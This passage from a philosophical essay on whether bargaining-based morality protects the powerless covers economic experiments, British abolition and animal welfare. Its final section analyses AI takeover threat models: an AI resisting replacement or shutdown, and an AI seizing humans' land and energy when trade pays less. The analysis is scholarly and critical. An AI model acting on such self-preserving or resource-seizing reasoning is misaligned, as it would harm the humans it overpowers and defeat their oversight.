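The feeling of responsibility may also wear off. Gantner and Oexl (2023), in *Respecting entitlements in legislative bargaining*, had people divide a surplus either by majority vote or by one person's decision. Once they had some experience, over a third of proposers gave at most 10% to partners whose consent they didn't need. People who had seen such lopsided outcomes were more likely to propose one. Other research has found that dictators give more when they believe other dictators give more. If generosity to the powerless depends on what people think is normal, it can spread, but a few greedy examples can undermine it.

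People with little power individually may gain it by acting together. In a version of the ultimatum game with several recipients, allocators shared more equally when recipients could easily act together against them than when collective action was hard or impossible. When it was hard, recipients became more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on. Binmore expects a similar process in whole societies, with standards of fairness slowly adjusting to the balance of power.

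Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, varied the payoffs so that the balance of power differed between versions of the game. Offers and acceptance rates changed with the balance of power, but the amounts people donated did not. This suggests that power changes what people can get out of one another more than it changes how much they care about each other.

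### Judging other people's bargains

Contractarians also need to explain moral judgment. Someone who drives a hard bargain may know that he is being unfair, so the behaviour of allocators doesn't establish what people think is right. In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman asked bystanders for their moral judgments in five experiments with 3,025 people in the United States.

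In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank is in the weaker bargaining position because he loses more if nobody goes. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate it would be for Frank to ask Sam to climb down, or for Sam to ask Frank. In other experiments, participants judged an outright refusal to do the unpleasant job. In all but one of the stories covered by the first two rows below, the parties had different amounts at stake. In the last two rows, one party had better alternatives, and the figures average five kinds of moral judgment.

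| | Stronger party does it | Weaker party does it |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking the other, unequal stakes** | 60.3 | 42.1 |
| **Refusing, unequal stakes** | 53.2 | 32.2 |
| **Asking the other, unequal alternatives** | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| **Refusing, unequal alternatives** | 40.9 | 31.9 |

People gave the stronger party more freedom in all four cases. The gap was widest in a story about two colleagues, one of whom has to rush to the airport for a client's signature. Refusing to go scored 21 for the man who would earn a $100,000 bonus from the deal and 69 for his colleague, who would get no bonus.

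The size of the advantage made almost no difference. In one experiment, Le Pargneux and Cushman changed how much the weaker party stood to lose, for example by making the bonus $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. Ratings of his refusal averaged 33, 31 and 31 as his position got weaker. Standard bargaining theory predicts worse terms for a party with more to lose, so participants don't seem to have worked out a bargain in any detail, and may just have asked who needed the deal more.

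People could answer that question without considering power, by assuming that whoever benefits more from a job should do more of the work. Frank gets back a wedding ring, while Sam gets back a cheap watch. Le Pargneux and Cushman accept that a principle like this could explain many of the answers, and that it might even pass Scanlon's test of being one that nobody could reasonably reject. A case involving a threat would better distinguish the two explanations, because in bargaining theory a mafia boss's advantage is much like Sam's. The researchers didn't test threats, but they think people would see extortion as plainly wrong. If so, people accept the stronger party's advantages only while both sides gain.

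In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked bystanders for the morally best way to split a fixed amount. In one study, the parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another, they could trade with someone else. In both, the answers overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and classic bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the researchers described a donation instead of a negotiation, people favoured equality or the worse-off party.

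Together with the rise in offers to powerless recipients, this suggests that people have separate norms for bargaining and for helping, and that how they see a situation decides which they apply. Hume's division between justice and humanity fits this pattern better than any attempt to derive all of morality from bargaining. But this pattern leaves weak bargainers badly placed, because bystanders, and sometimes the weak themselves, may approve of their poor terms. Le Pargneux and Cushman cite modified ultimatum games from Lois and Riedl's *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions* (2022) as evidence that disadvantaged players' ideas of fairness can work against their own interests.

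People can also judge an act by what those affected would have agreed to if they had bargained. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) call this virtual bargaining in *When rules are over-ruled*, and propose that it is one way people decide when to set a rule aside. Suppose your neighbour is away and you see water running from a burst pipe in her kitchen. You break a £50 window to get in and save her £5,000 of damage. You have broken a rule about other people's property, but she would have agreed if you could have reached her, so most people would presumably excuse you. Levine, Chater and colleagues base a theory of moral judgment on this idea in *Resource-rational contractualism*. In their theory, the ideal judgment is the one rational bargainers would agree on.

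How virtual bargaining treats the powerless depends on how people imagine the negotiation. Levine and colleagues allow that people might look for the largest total benefit, or might take account of what each party could get elsewhere. Suppose a farmer would gain 5 from a smaller cage and his hen would lose 8. The first method counts against the smaller cage because it lowers the total by 3. Under the second, the hen has no means of stopping the farmer because she can't leave or refuse. Evidence that people use virtual bargaining therefore doesn't yet show whether they protect those who couldn't have bargained.

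### Competing to be chosen

Evolution might explain why people care about fairness even when they aren't calculating. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that the sense of fairness arose because our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners. In this theory, a person can leave a cheat for a better partner, whereas a player in Axelrod's tournaments has to stay and can only punish the cheat.

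Suppose two foragers can gather 100 together, and each could easily find another partner who would split the food equally. Someone who offers only 40 loses partners, and someone who offers 60 keeps them but has less to eat than people who offer 50, so over many generations those who offer half do best. People also watch and talk about one another. A person who worked out at each meal whether he could get away with taking more would sooner or later make a mistake, which someone who really dislikes unfairness is less likely to do. This is close to Gauthier's argument for becoming a constrained maximizer, except that the disposition comes from natural selection rather than from an individual's choice. It could also explain some of the money that people give away in dictator games, since a dislike of unfairness doesn't disappear whenever being fair brings no benefit.

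Half is the fair share in this example only because both foragers have equally good alternatives. If Ann could get 50 elsewhere and Bob only 20, an equal split of the surplus gives her 65 and him 35. So the theory can explain unequal norms as well as equal ones. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in a commentary on the 2013 paper that bargaining power can produce unfair norms. The judgments that Le Pargneux and Cushman collected seem to support his argument.

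The theory predicts that a person whom nobody would choose as a partner will receive very little. Others lose no partner by giving her nothing, so competition doesn't directly push them to be fair to her. She might still benefit if people's sense of fairness is too crude to exclude her, or if onlookers prefer partners who treat her well. The second possibility is the reputation argument that Silvers and Francis made about trust.

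Neither possibility easily explains why offers rise when recipients lose the last of their power. The feeling of responsibility that Handgraaf and colleagues describe looks more like what parents feel for their children. Natural selection could favour that feeling without any bargaining, because children carry their parents' genes. This is a guess, but it would explain why people can be kinder to someone who is helpless than to someone who is only weak.

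### Small gifts between equals

The stakes in these experiments are very low. The allocators in van Dijk and colleagues' first experiment had at most 10 guilders to divide, about $4 at the time, and only 15 of them would be paid. Le Pargneux and Cushman's participants made judgments about imaginary people and gave up nothing. People might be less willing to share with a stranger if it meant giving up half their land rather than a dollar.

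Giving in the dictator game also falls by about half under double-blind procedures, which keep even the experimenter from knowing who gave what. It rises when the recipient is identified. In one experiment, telling dictators the recipient's family name raised the average gift from 18% to 27%. In another, where dictators could see the recipients and learn something about them, the average reached 52%. Many powerless beings are neither visible nor known by name to those who affect them.

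People also give less when they feel entitled to the money, and those who hold power outside the laboratory often believe they have earned it. *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* reports that offers fell in earlier studies that strengthened people's sense of having earned or owned the money. In its own experiment, by contrast, dictators who doubled their budget by luck gave about 37% of their tokens, compared with about 27% normally.

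In the standard version of the game, a dictator can only give or keep. The most damaging result is that most of the giving stops when dictators can also take money from the recipient, and those who do take tend to take as much as they can. People may therefore give the usual 20 to 30% to avoid making the greediest choice available. The Europeans Hume described were like the dictators who could take.

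Finally, the recipients are people, often students much like the allocators, and they are powerless only during the game. In van Dijk and colleagues' experiment, the students read that chance had decided the roles, so each allocator could easily imagine having been the recipient. A contractarian can reply that dictators are following habits they learned among people who can respond to how they are treated, just as Sugden's workers might come to help colleagues who could never contribute. The games can't rule this out because, unlike hens or people born three hundred years from now, every recipient is somebody's possible partner the next day.

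## The historical record of including the powerless

Whole societies have sometimes paid to protect people or animals who seemed unable to force or buy better treatment, with far more at stake than in dictator games. If morality comes from bargaining, such cases should be rare, or the protected group should turn out to have had more power than it seemed to have.

### The inclusivist anomaly

Allen Buchanan and Russell (now Rachell) Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that such protection is now widespread and that the usual evolutionary account of morality can't explain it. On that account, morality evolved because it helped group members cooperate, often against other groups. Natural selection would then favour people who cared about possible partners but not about anyone else. Early humans who refused to exploit animals, for example, would have had less food and clothing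 than their rivals.

Buchanan and Powell list four features of modern morality that don't fit this account:

- Many people think that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself.
- Many people no longer accept race, sex or religion as a reason to give someone a lower moral status.
- Many people believe that all human beings have rights, whatever their own government's laws say and however little they can offer others.
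- Many people think it unjust to exploit a weak group even when it is safe to do so, or to deny support to people too disabled to contribute.

They call this mismatch the inclusivist anomaly. They also stress that people act on these beliefs at some cost, since taxpayers fund the inspectors, courts and carers that the resulting laws require.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's explanation is closer to contractarianism. Buchanan and Powell read his book *The Ethical Project* (2011) as arguing that wider concern has become prudent, partly because technology gives the poor and oppressed new means of violent retaliation. They answer that neglect mostly harms the people neglected, and that rich countries seem to lose little by it. Retaliation also can't explain concern for animals. Kitcher suggests that domestication brought animals into a larger cooperative society, but a farmer can treat his animals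 badly and still profit from them.

The anomaly is a serious problem for anyone who thinks all moral concern is strategic, but a smaller one for someone like Hume, who bases justice on mutual advantage and kindness on sympathy. The size of the anomaly also depends on how powerless the groups really were.

### Threat and plenty

In their own explanation, Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators, because armour slows them down and takes energy to grow. Hostility to outsiders, on this theory, develops in people who grow up among signs of danger from other groups, such as disease, raids or competition for food, and is weaker in people who don't. Inclusive morality is therefore a "luxury good" that spreads only once a society is fairly rich and safe.

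For a society to include the powerless, its people need more than safety and wealth. They must be able to question and change the rules they inherited, even when they lose something by doing so, and they need ways to spread new ideas, such as printing and literacy.

The timing of reform supports the theory. Large movements against slavery and cruelty to animals arose after productivity began to grow quickly in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Hostility to outsiders tends to rise during severe recessions and epidemics. Buchanan and Powell also cite ultimatum games run by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which people from societies with developed markets treated strangers more fairly than people from societies without them.

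The market finding fits contractarianism at least as well, because a market turns strangers into possible partners. The evidence about recessions concerns outsiders who might compete for jobs. Neither finding is much evidence about beings who can't trade or compete.

The theory is also hard to refute, because it counts imagined threats as well as real ones. In 1927, when the United States was already one of the world's richest countries, its Supreme Court upheld the forced sterilisation of people whom states judged mentally unfit. The theory can still explain this ruling, because eugenicists had described these people as a danger to the nation. But people who exclude a group usually claim that it is dangerous, so the theory could explain almost any exclusion after the fact.

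### British abolition

When the British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, Britain had more to lose than any other country. Its ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's colonies, and Britain went on suppressing other countries' slave trades until 1867.

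Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 5,000 lives and an average of 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. They divide the economic cost as follows:

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade and the goods supplied to it | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
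| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveowners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic work | 0.05% |

The items add up to 1.95%, slightly more than the stated total. A larger uncertainty is that most of the cost is business Britain might have done if it had kept the slave trade. Government spending on enforcement and compensation was only 0.14% of national income. Rich countries gave 0.23% of theirs in development aid with no commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996, so the campaign cost far more than modern aid only if the lost trade is included.

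The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline, so there was little trade left to lose, and that abolition served British capitalism. Seymour Drescher disputed Williams's argument in *Econocide* (1977), and The New York Review of Books names several leading historians who also reject it. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, likewise concludes that people deliberately ended the trade at great cost to themselves. Petley notes that recent research has added new perspectives on when and why the planters declined.

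The production figures are strong evidence against Williams. Britain's share of both the slave trade and the sugar trade was still rising just before 1807. Over the next 35 years, sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210% in competing slave economies. Some abolitionists also expected to lose money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they thought ending it would reduce their exports to Africa.

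Britons may also have had motives other than concern for Africans. Kaufmann and Pape find that the movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish England. Someone who fears divine punishment has a selfish reason to protect people who have no power to punish him.

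British leaders also had political motives for banning the slave trade in 1807. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the ruling Tory elite accepted the ban to improve its tarnished reputation. Blackburn adds in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that Congress was about to end slave imports to the United States, and British leaders didn't want the Americans to take the moral credit.

Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. Jamaica's Baptist War began as a strike at Christmas 1831. Age of Revolutions' *Revolutionary Jamaica* (2017) reports that between 20,000 and 60,000 of the island's 300,000 enslaved people joined it, and claims that revolts in the colonies won emancipation and that British abolitionism served mainly as propaganda. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, writes that the rebels damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates and that troops and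 militia reportedly killed about 500 enslaved people. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* reports about 900 dead and more than 300 executions. A week after the authorities hanged the leader, Samuel Sharpe, Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition. Ward holds that Parliament voted for abolition in 1833 to prevent more disorder.

The rebels couldn't win, but they could do enough damage to make slavery more expensive to maintain, so a bargaining theory predicts that revolts will improve the terms that the powerful offer. Buchanan and Powell's theory suggests the opposite, because a frightened public should become less inclusive. Blackburn describes how the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, helped to stall reform in Britain in the 1790s, whereas the Jamaican revolt seems to have brought emancipation forward. By then Britain was safer and already had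 a large abolitionist movement, which may be why the second revolt had a different effect.

The terms of emancipation closely followed bargaining power. Parliament paid £20 million, about 5% of a year's national income, to the slaveowners, who could have obstructed the law. This was about £25 for each of the 800,000 enslaved people the law would eventually free, who received nothing themselves. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. That may be true, but it meant compensating the people who had done the wrong.

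Bargaining explains much less about the naval patrols. The enslaved people on ships bound for Brazil could neither help nor harm Britain, yet at the campaign's height over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was looking for slave ships. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, though they reduced the trade only modestly before Brazil passed its own ban in 1850, partly under British pressure. According to Marginal Revolution, Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason members supported them. Kaufmann and Pape think inertia and national prestige may also have kept the policy going by the 1840s. Even so, the patrols are the best evidence in this history that a state will pay to protect people who have no power over it.

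### Votes for people who might revolt

The extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe fits a bargaining theory better. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed a model in which a rich minority holds power and a poor majority is only occasionally organised enough to revolt. When revolt is likely, the rich can offer money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is a more credible promise because it lets the poor influence taxes even when they are not organised enough to revolt.

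Suppose the poor get 10 a year, the rich could give them up to 10 more, and a revolution would leave the poor with 14 every year. If the poor can threaten revolution only one year in five, and the rich pay only in those years, the poor get 20 now but an average of 12 in later years. Unless they care little about the future, they are better off revolting. If they can vote for taxes that give them 16 every year, they have no reason to revolt, and the rich avoid losing everything.

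A more constant threat of revolt makes giving the poor the vote less necessary. If the poor could revolt in four years out of five, payments in those years would give them 18 on average, enough for the rich to keep the peace without sharing power.

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is one of the cases that fit the model best. It followed serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to prevent revolution. But the model explains only why elites share power with people who can threaten them. It does not explain why New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after a campaign of petitions and with no prospect of a women's revolution.

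A bargain over votes can also help people who aren't part of it. Kaufmann and Pape write that Dissenters and other abolitionists provided the decisive margin for reform in 1832, which allowed them to demand emancipation in return. This resembles Cohen's secondary standing, in which a party with bargaining power makes someone else's protection a condition of the deal. Such protection depends on what the advocates and their allies are willing to pay. Duties that favoured sugar grown by free labour cost British consumers an extra £5 million or more a year. In 1846 Parliament removed the difference in duties, and consumers could again buy cheap sugar that slaves had grown in other countries.

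### Agreements to dominate

Agreements among powerful people can also keep others powerless. Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract*, a counterpart to Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract*, describes an implicit agreement among men to dominate women. Pateman calls her account a "conjectural history" and uses the idea of a contract to explain oppression, not to justify it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that both contracts have three kinds of terms. Under the moral terms, the lives of the dominant group count for more than other lives, and the political terms deny everyone else effective power. The epistemological terms, which concern what people may believe, require members of the dominant group to think themselves intellectually superior. In later work, Pateman adds a "settler contract" through which colonists took native peoples' land, much like the Europeans in Hume's example.

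These books interpret history and don't measure how much of it came from agreement. Similar patterns can arise without agreement, as they did among Axtell and colleagues' simulated agents. But the history of laws on slavery, segregation and marriage leaves little doubt that people have cooperated to dominate others, sometimes for centuries.

Contractarians who follow Gauthier reply that these contracts are irrational, because a dominant group loses what women and non-white people could have contributed as partners.

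Whether this is true depends on how much domination costs. In the earlier example of two men who could make 60 together, the stronger kept 25 by force but would have had 30 from a bargain that started from peace. If guards cost less and force left him with 35, he would do better by force. He could do better still by offering terms that split the remaining gains, leaving him with 45 and the weaker man with 15. The weaker man would be irrational to refuse, but the deal would preserve most of the stronger man's advantage.

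The evidence against Williams is a problem for the contractarian reply. If slavery was still profitable when Britain gave it up, slaveowners weren't irrational to keep people enslaved. Gauthier's proviso would condemn how they gained their advantage, but slaveowners who expected to keep that advantage had no selfish reason to respect the proviso.

Pateman thinks contractarianism by its nature permits domination. Mills thinks people can use a contract theory to help end domination, by starting from existing injustice and asking how to remove it. But his theory is contractualist, because he assumes from the start that people are moral equals.

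### Disabled people, children and animals

Enslaved people, workers and women all had some power, because they could work, refuse to work and organise. Laws that protect severely disabled people, young children and animals are a better test of whether concern extends to those with almost no power.

Many disabled people have some power and have used it. In 1977, more than a hundred protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the US government signed rules against disability discrimination. People with severe intellectual disabilities have depended more on others. In 1971, a parents' association sued Pennsylvania to get their children into public schools.

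Buchanan and Powell point out that many countries spend heavily on the rights of people with intellectual disabilities, even when money is short. Becker's insurance argument could explain part of this spending, since anyone might have a disabled child. It explains less well why voters keep paying for adults whose parents have died and who clearly will never be able to repay them.

Children should be easier than animals for a contractarian to include, because they grow up to be workers, neighbours and carers. Yet Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and had no general law against cruelty to children until 1889. The bargaining power of children and cattle can't explain this order. The law may have taken longer to protect children because doing so meant interfering with parents, who had power and regarded discipline as their own business.

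Animals have the least power of all. Buchanan and Powell cite bans on blood sports, limits on experiments, and expensive efforts to reduce animals' pain and fear at slaughter. They find this progress especially encouraging because people outside the oppressed group drove it.

The number of farmed animals makes the record look much worse. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens. The American humane slaughter law, one of Buchanan and Powell's examples, does not cover poultry, so it excludes the great majority of land animals slaughtered in the United States.

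These laws fit the bargain that Bob made for his dog, in which an animal gets protection if its advocates value that protection more than everyone else loses by it. Few people lose anything when a government bans cockfighting or research on great apes, but giving every chicken much more space would raise the price of food for most people. Prosperity may make people more concerned about animals, as Buchanan and Powell would expect, but it also lets them buy more meat.

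Bargaining therefore helps to explain how much the advocates achieved, but not why they wanted to help animals. Buchanan and Powell consider whether this wish is a side effect of sympathy that evolved in small groups and is now triggered by pictures of distant suffering. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people can be cruel to those near them. In the Rwandan genocide, for instance, many killers attacked their own neighbours.

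They think reasoning also matters. Someone who condemns cruelty to dogs and learns that pigs feel pain in much the same way may notice her views are inconsistent and change them. This is plausible, but it assumes she already cares about dogs for their own sake. An agent that cared about no animal could look at the same evidence and find no inconsistency.

### Few cases, and advocates with power

The British movements against the slave trade and cruelty to animals were connected. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, also helped found the society that became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Both movements drew on similar religious ideas. If one religious revival inspired both, they provide less evidence that wealth and safety generally lead to inclusion than two unrelated movements would.

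Kaufmann and Pape find only one clear case of a state taking what they define as costly moral action abroad. They chose to study British abolition because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. An extreme case can show that such sacrifice is possible, but not how often to expect it. Their account suggests that abolition might not have happened without a close balance between the political parties.

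Individual motives are hard to separate even in this well-documented case. A Dissenter who signed a petition may have pitied enslaved people, feared God's judgment and wanted to weaken the aristocracy, and his signature doesn't show which reason mattered most to him.

Every group that gained legal protection had advocates with votes, money or social standing. The historical record therefore can't show how powerless beings would fare where nobody powerful cared about them. It probably also overstates how often powerless groups gained protection, because those that never found an advocate left fewer traces.

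Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence: Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, thinks that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to pessimists about human nature. If inclusive morality appears only in favourable conditions, he argues, it is unrealistic where it matters. Buchanan and Powell can reply that people can create those conditions through better medicine, trade and government, and they see no sign that inclusive institutions are about to collapse. But they accept that serious danger or scarcity could undo what these institutions have achieved, and intense future competition could bring both.

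## Arguments about a future with agents far stronger than humans

In most of the cases so far, humans held the power and decided how to treat the weak. If AI systems become far more capable than people, humans could be like Hume's weak creatures, able to reason but unable to resist. A contractarian then has to ask whether the strong would have any reason to include humans in their moral agreement.

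### Big and Little

Carlsmith poses the problem with two men called Big and Little. Each can make one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other, so if they help each other, both get two days instead of one. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive, and if he is an egoist, he will.

Little can't offer Big enough to avoid being burned. Even if he gave Big two days and asked for nothing, Big would have only three, counting the one he makes for himself, which is no better than burning Little. Gauthier's proviso doesn't help Little either, since Big doesn't need his agreement.

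Big has more reason to spare Little if they face the same choice every week. After burning him, Big would have only the one happy day a week he makes for himself, so he does better to keep helping Little if the chance of another week is at least one half. But if Little's land would give Big a second happy day each week, Big gains a day by killing Little and loses nothing later.

Carlsmith thinks that trying to derive ordinary morality from game theory can distort our predictions about advanced AI. He warns against expecting "paperclippers", imaginary agents that want only to make paperclips, to become cooperative liberals once they are clever enough. Gauthier's liberal individual grows fond of her partners, but that is a fact about human psychology. Carlsmith also points out that bargaining could protect a machine with no consciousness, if it had enough to offer.

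He still thinks cooperation might prevent wars between agents with very different values. But such a peace could be stable without being fair, and even a peace that was fair to all its makers could leave out minds that had no part in making it.

### Trade with a more productive partner

A much stronger agent might still gain by trading with us. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the work better, so that it could use its processing power on primes.

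The example assumes that Alice can't seize Betty's office. Suppose a woman's work is worth 6 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that support her would yield 10 if the AI used them itself. If her property is safe, the AI has to pay for whatever it wants from her, and she can refuse or ask for up to 10. If the AI can take her property, it gains 10 and loses the 6 from her work. Comparative advantage explains why owners benefit from exchange, but it doesn't give a strong agent a reason to let the weak keep their property.

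Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can fail in this way. An AI that is short of computer chips may benefit from hiring people, who don't need specialised chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and its best option is to take over the world's power supply. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. That might help for a while, but an agent with an endless goal will always be short of something, and people take up space and materials as well as energy.

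Being useful does not always protect people, even from other humans. Salib and Goldstein mention that inquisitors in Portugal targeted the richest Jewish merchants because they could extort the most from them. This damaged Portuguese trade, but the inquisitors kept what they took.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some legal rights to make property safer for both humans and AIs. At present, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the owner's by only 40%, the owner has a reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A capable AI would foresee this and have a reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to shut it down.

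They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave one another alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. A legal right not to be switched off has a similar weakness. Humans lose roughly as much from it as the AI gains, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when it suited them.

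Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Humans and AIs could then make many small exchanges, such as computing power for a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 units from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

The calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones, and Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange has a chance δ of being followed by another, trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. This exceeds 5,000 only if the chance that trade ends after any given exchange is below 0.06%. Above that, no number of exchanges is enough. With one exchange a day, peace could hold despite a risk of about 20% a year that trade would end, but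 with one exchange a year, that risk would have to be below 0.06% a year.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but think legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

How humans fare in a stable peace depends on what would happen in a war. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, and they can share the 20% they save by keeping the peace. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 76% and humans 4%. Both would still prefer peace, but humans could end up with anything from 4% to 24%. If the AI were certain to win without destroying or using up any resources, peace would save nothing for the two sides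 to share. Salib and Goldstein agree that cooperation ends at that point, though they argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach it.

Their argument is about human safety, and they say that the welfare of AIs might matter for other reasons. They would deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep comprehensive privacy on safety grounds. Under their argument, humans have no reason to grant rights to an AI they can control indefinitely, even if it can suffer. An obsolete digital mind would gain little from the right to make contracts if nobody wanted anything from it.

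### Insurance against future weakness

A dominant AI might later face something stronger, such as its own successor, a rival or an alien civilisation, so it has some reason to support a norm that the strong spare the weak. Suppose protecting humans uses 1% of its resources, it has a 10% chance of meeting something stronger, and being spared would then be worth 50% of its resources. Protecting humans benefits it only if doing so raises its chance of being spared in such a meeting by more than 20 percentage points.

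For that to happen, the stronger newcomer would have to know how the AI had treated humans and have some reason to care. The AI could also support a less demanding norm that protects only former rivals. Eriksson found the same weakness in Vanderschraaf's game.

A binding agreement would be more reliable than a norm. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers agreements that rivals could make before artificial general intelligence (AGI) transforms the world. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. They could instead agree to take 5,000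 each.

The table shows how the deal changes as one side becomes more likely to win. Shares are percentages of the 10,000 units. The surplus is what remains after each side gets the least it would accept. The last column uses Nash's bargaining rule.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Surplus | Weaker side's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 50% |
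| 90% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% | 6% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% | 1.5% |

Even at 99%, the weaker side would get about 150 units, fifteen times what it started with. Forethought proves that the expected surplus only shrinks as the two sides learn who is likely to win, so both can gain by agreeing early. By the same reasoning, humans would get better terms from AI systems if they bargained while the outcome of a conflict was still in doubt.

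All of this gain comes from the two sides' dislike of risk. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may value 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000. Such an agent would value an even chance of winning everything the same as getting half for certain, so it would gain nothing from the deal unless a conflict would also destroy resources.

Enforcement is the other difficulty, since whichever side pulls ahead has a reason to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace while monitoring each other, or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers. Program equilibrium shows how such commitments could work between agents that can read each other's code, but governments may find it hard to check what a rival's system does. Forethought is unsure whether a deal this large is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

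A deal could also be unfair even if everyone keeps it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold them cheaply to a few insiders. Forethought therefore suggests safeguards on private deals, such as a limit on how much of their future wealth people can commit and ways to cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when made.

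Forethought compares these early deals to choosing behind a veil of ignorance, but concedes that the veil is only partial. The American and Chinese negotiators don't know which country will win, but they know they are human, so their uncertainty gives them no selfish reason to protect animals such as hens.

### Norms among distant civilisations

Some writers extend the argument to civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. Two such civilisations might each work out what the other would do and cooperate on that basis. Philosophers call this cooperation "acausal" because neither side causally affects the other.

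Andrew Critch, who helped to prove that programs can cooperate by finding proofs about each other, thinks that many civilisations could independently work out which norms nearly all of them would endorse. He considers this more important than trades between particular pairs of civilisations. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" and thinks that human moral philosophers have been doing something similar for a long time. His main candidates are norms about boundaries, such as skin, the walls of a home or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. Under such norms, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth.

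Nick Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host" gives power a larger role. The host would be the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail across the universe, perhaps advanced civilisations or AIs. Bostrom thinks that if such a host exists, we should take its norms into account when we build powerful AI.

Critch uses a theorem related to Löb's to show how support for a norm can confirm itself without agents reasoning endlessly about each other's reasoning. But the theorem applies to any norm that agents are disposed to support in the right way, so it doesn't favour a norm that protects everyone over one that requires consent only from beings able to give or refuse it. The most powerful civilisations would also have the least to gain from either norm, unless they were unsure of their relative power.

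Critch himself strongly suspects that these norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey automatically, and he doesn't think they will save us from atrocities or extinction. The cosmic host offers the weak even less assurance, because we have no evidence of what it would want for them.

### Whether wiser societies would agree

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that it is unlikely that most people with power would converge on the right moral view and act on it. If so, better moral understanding alone may not lead future societies to treat the powerless well.

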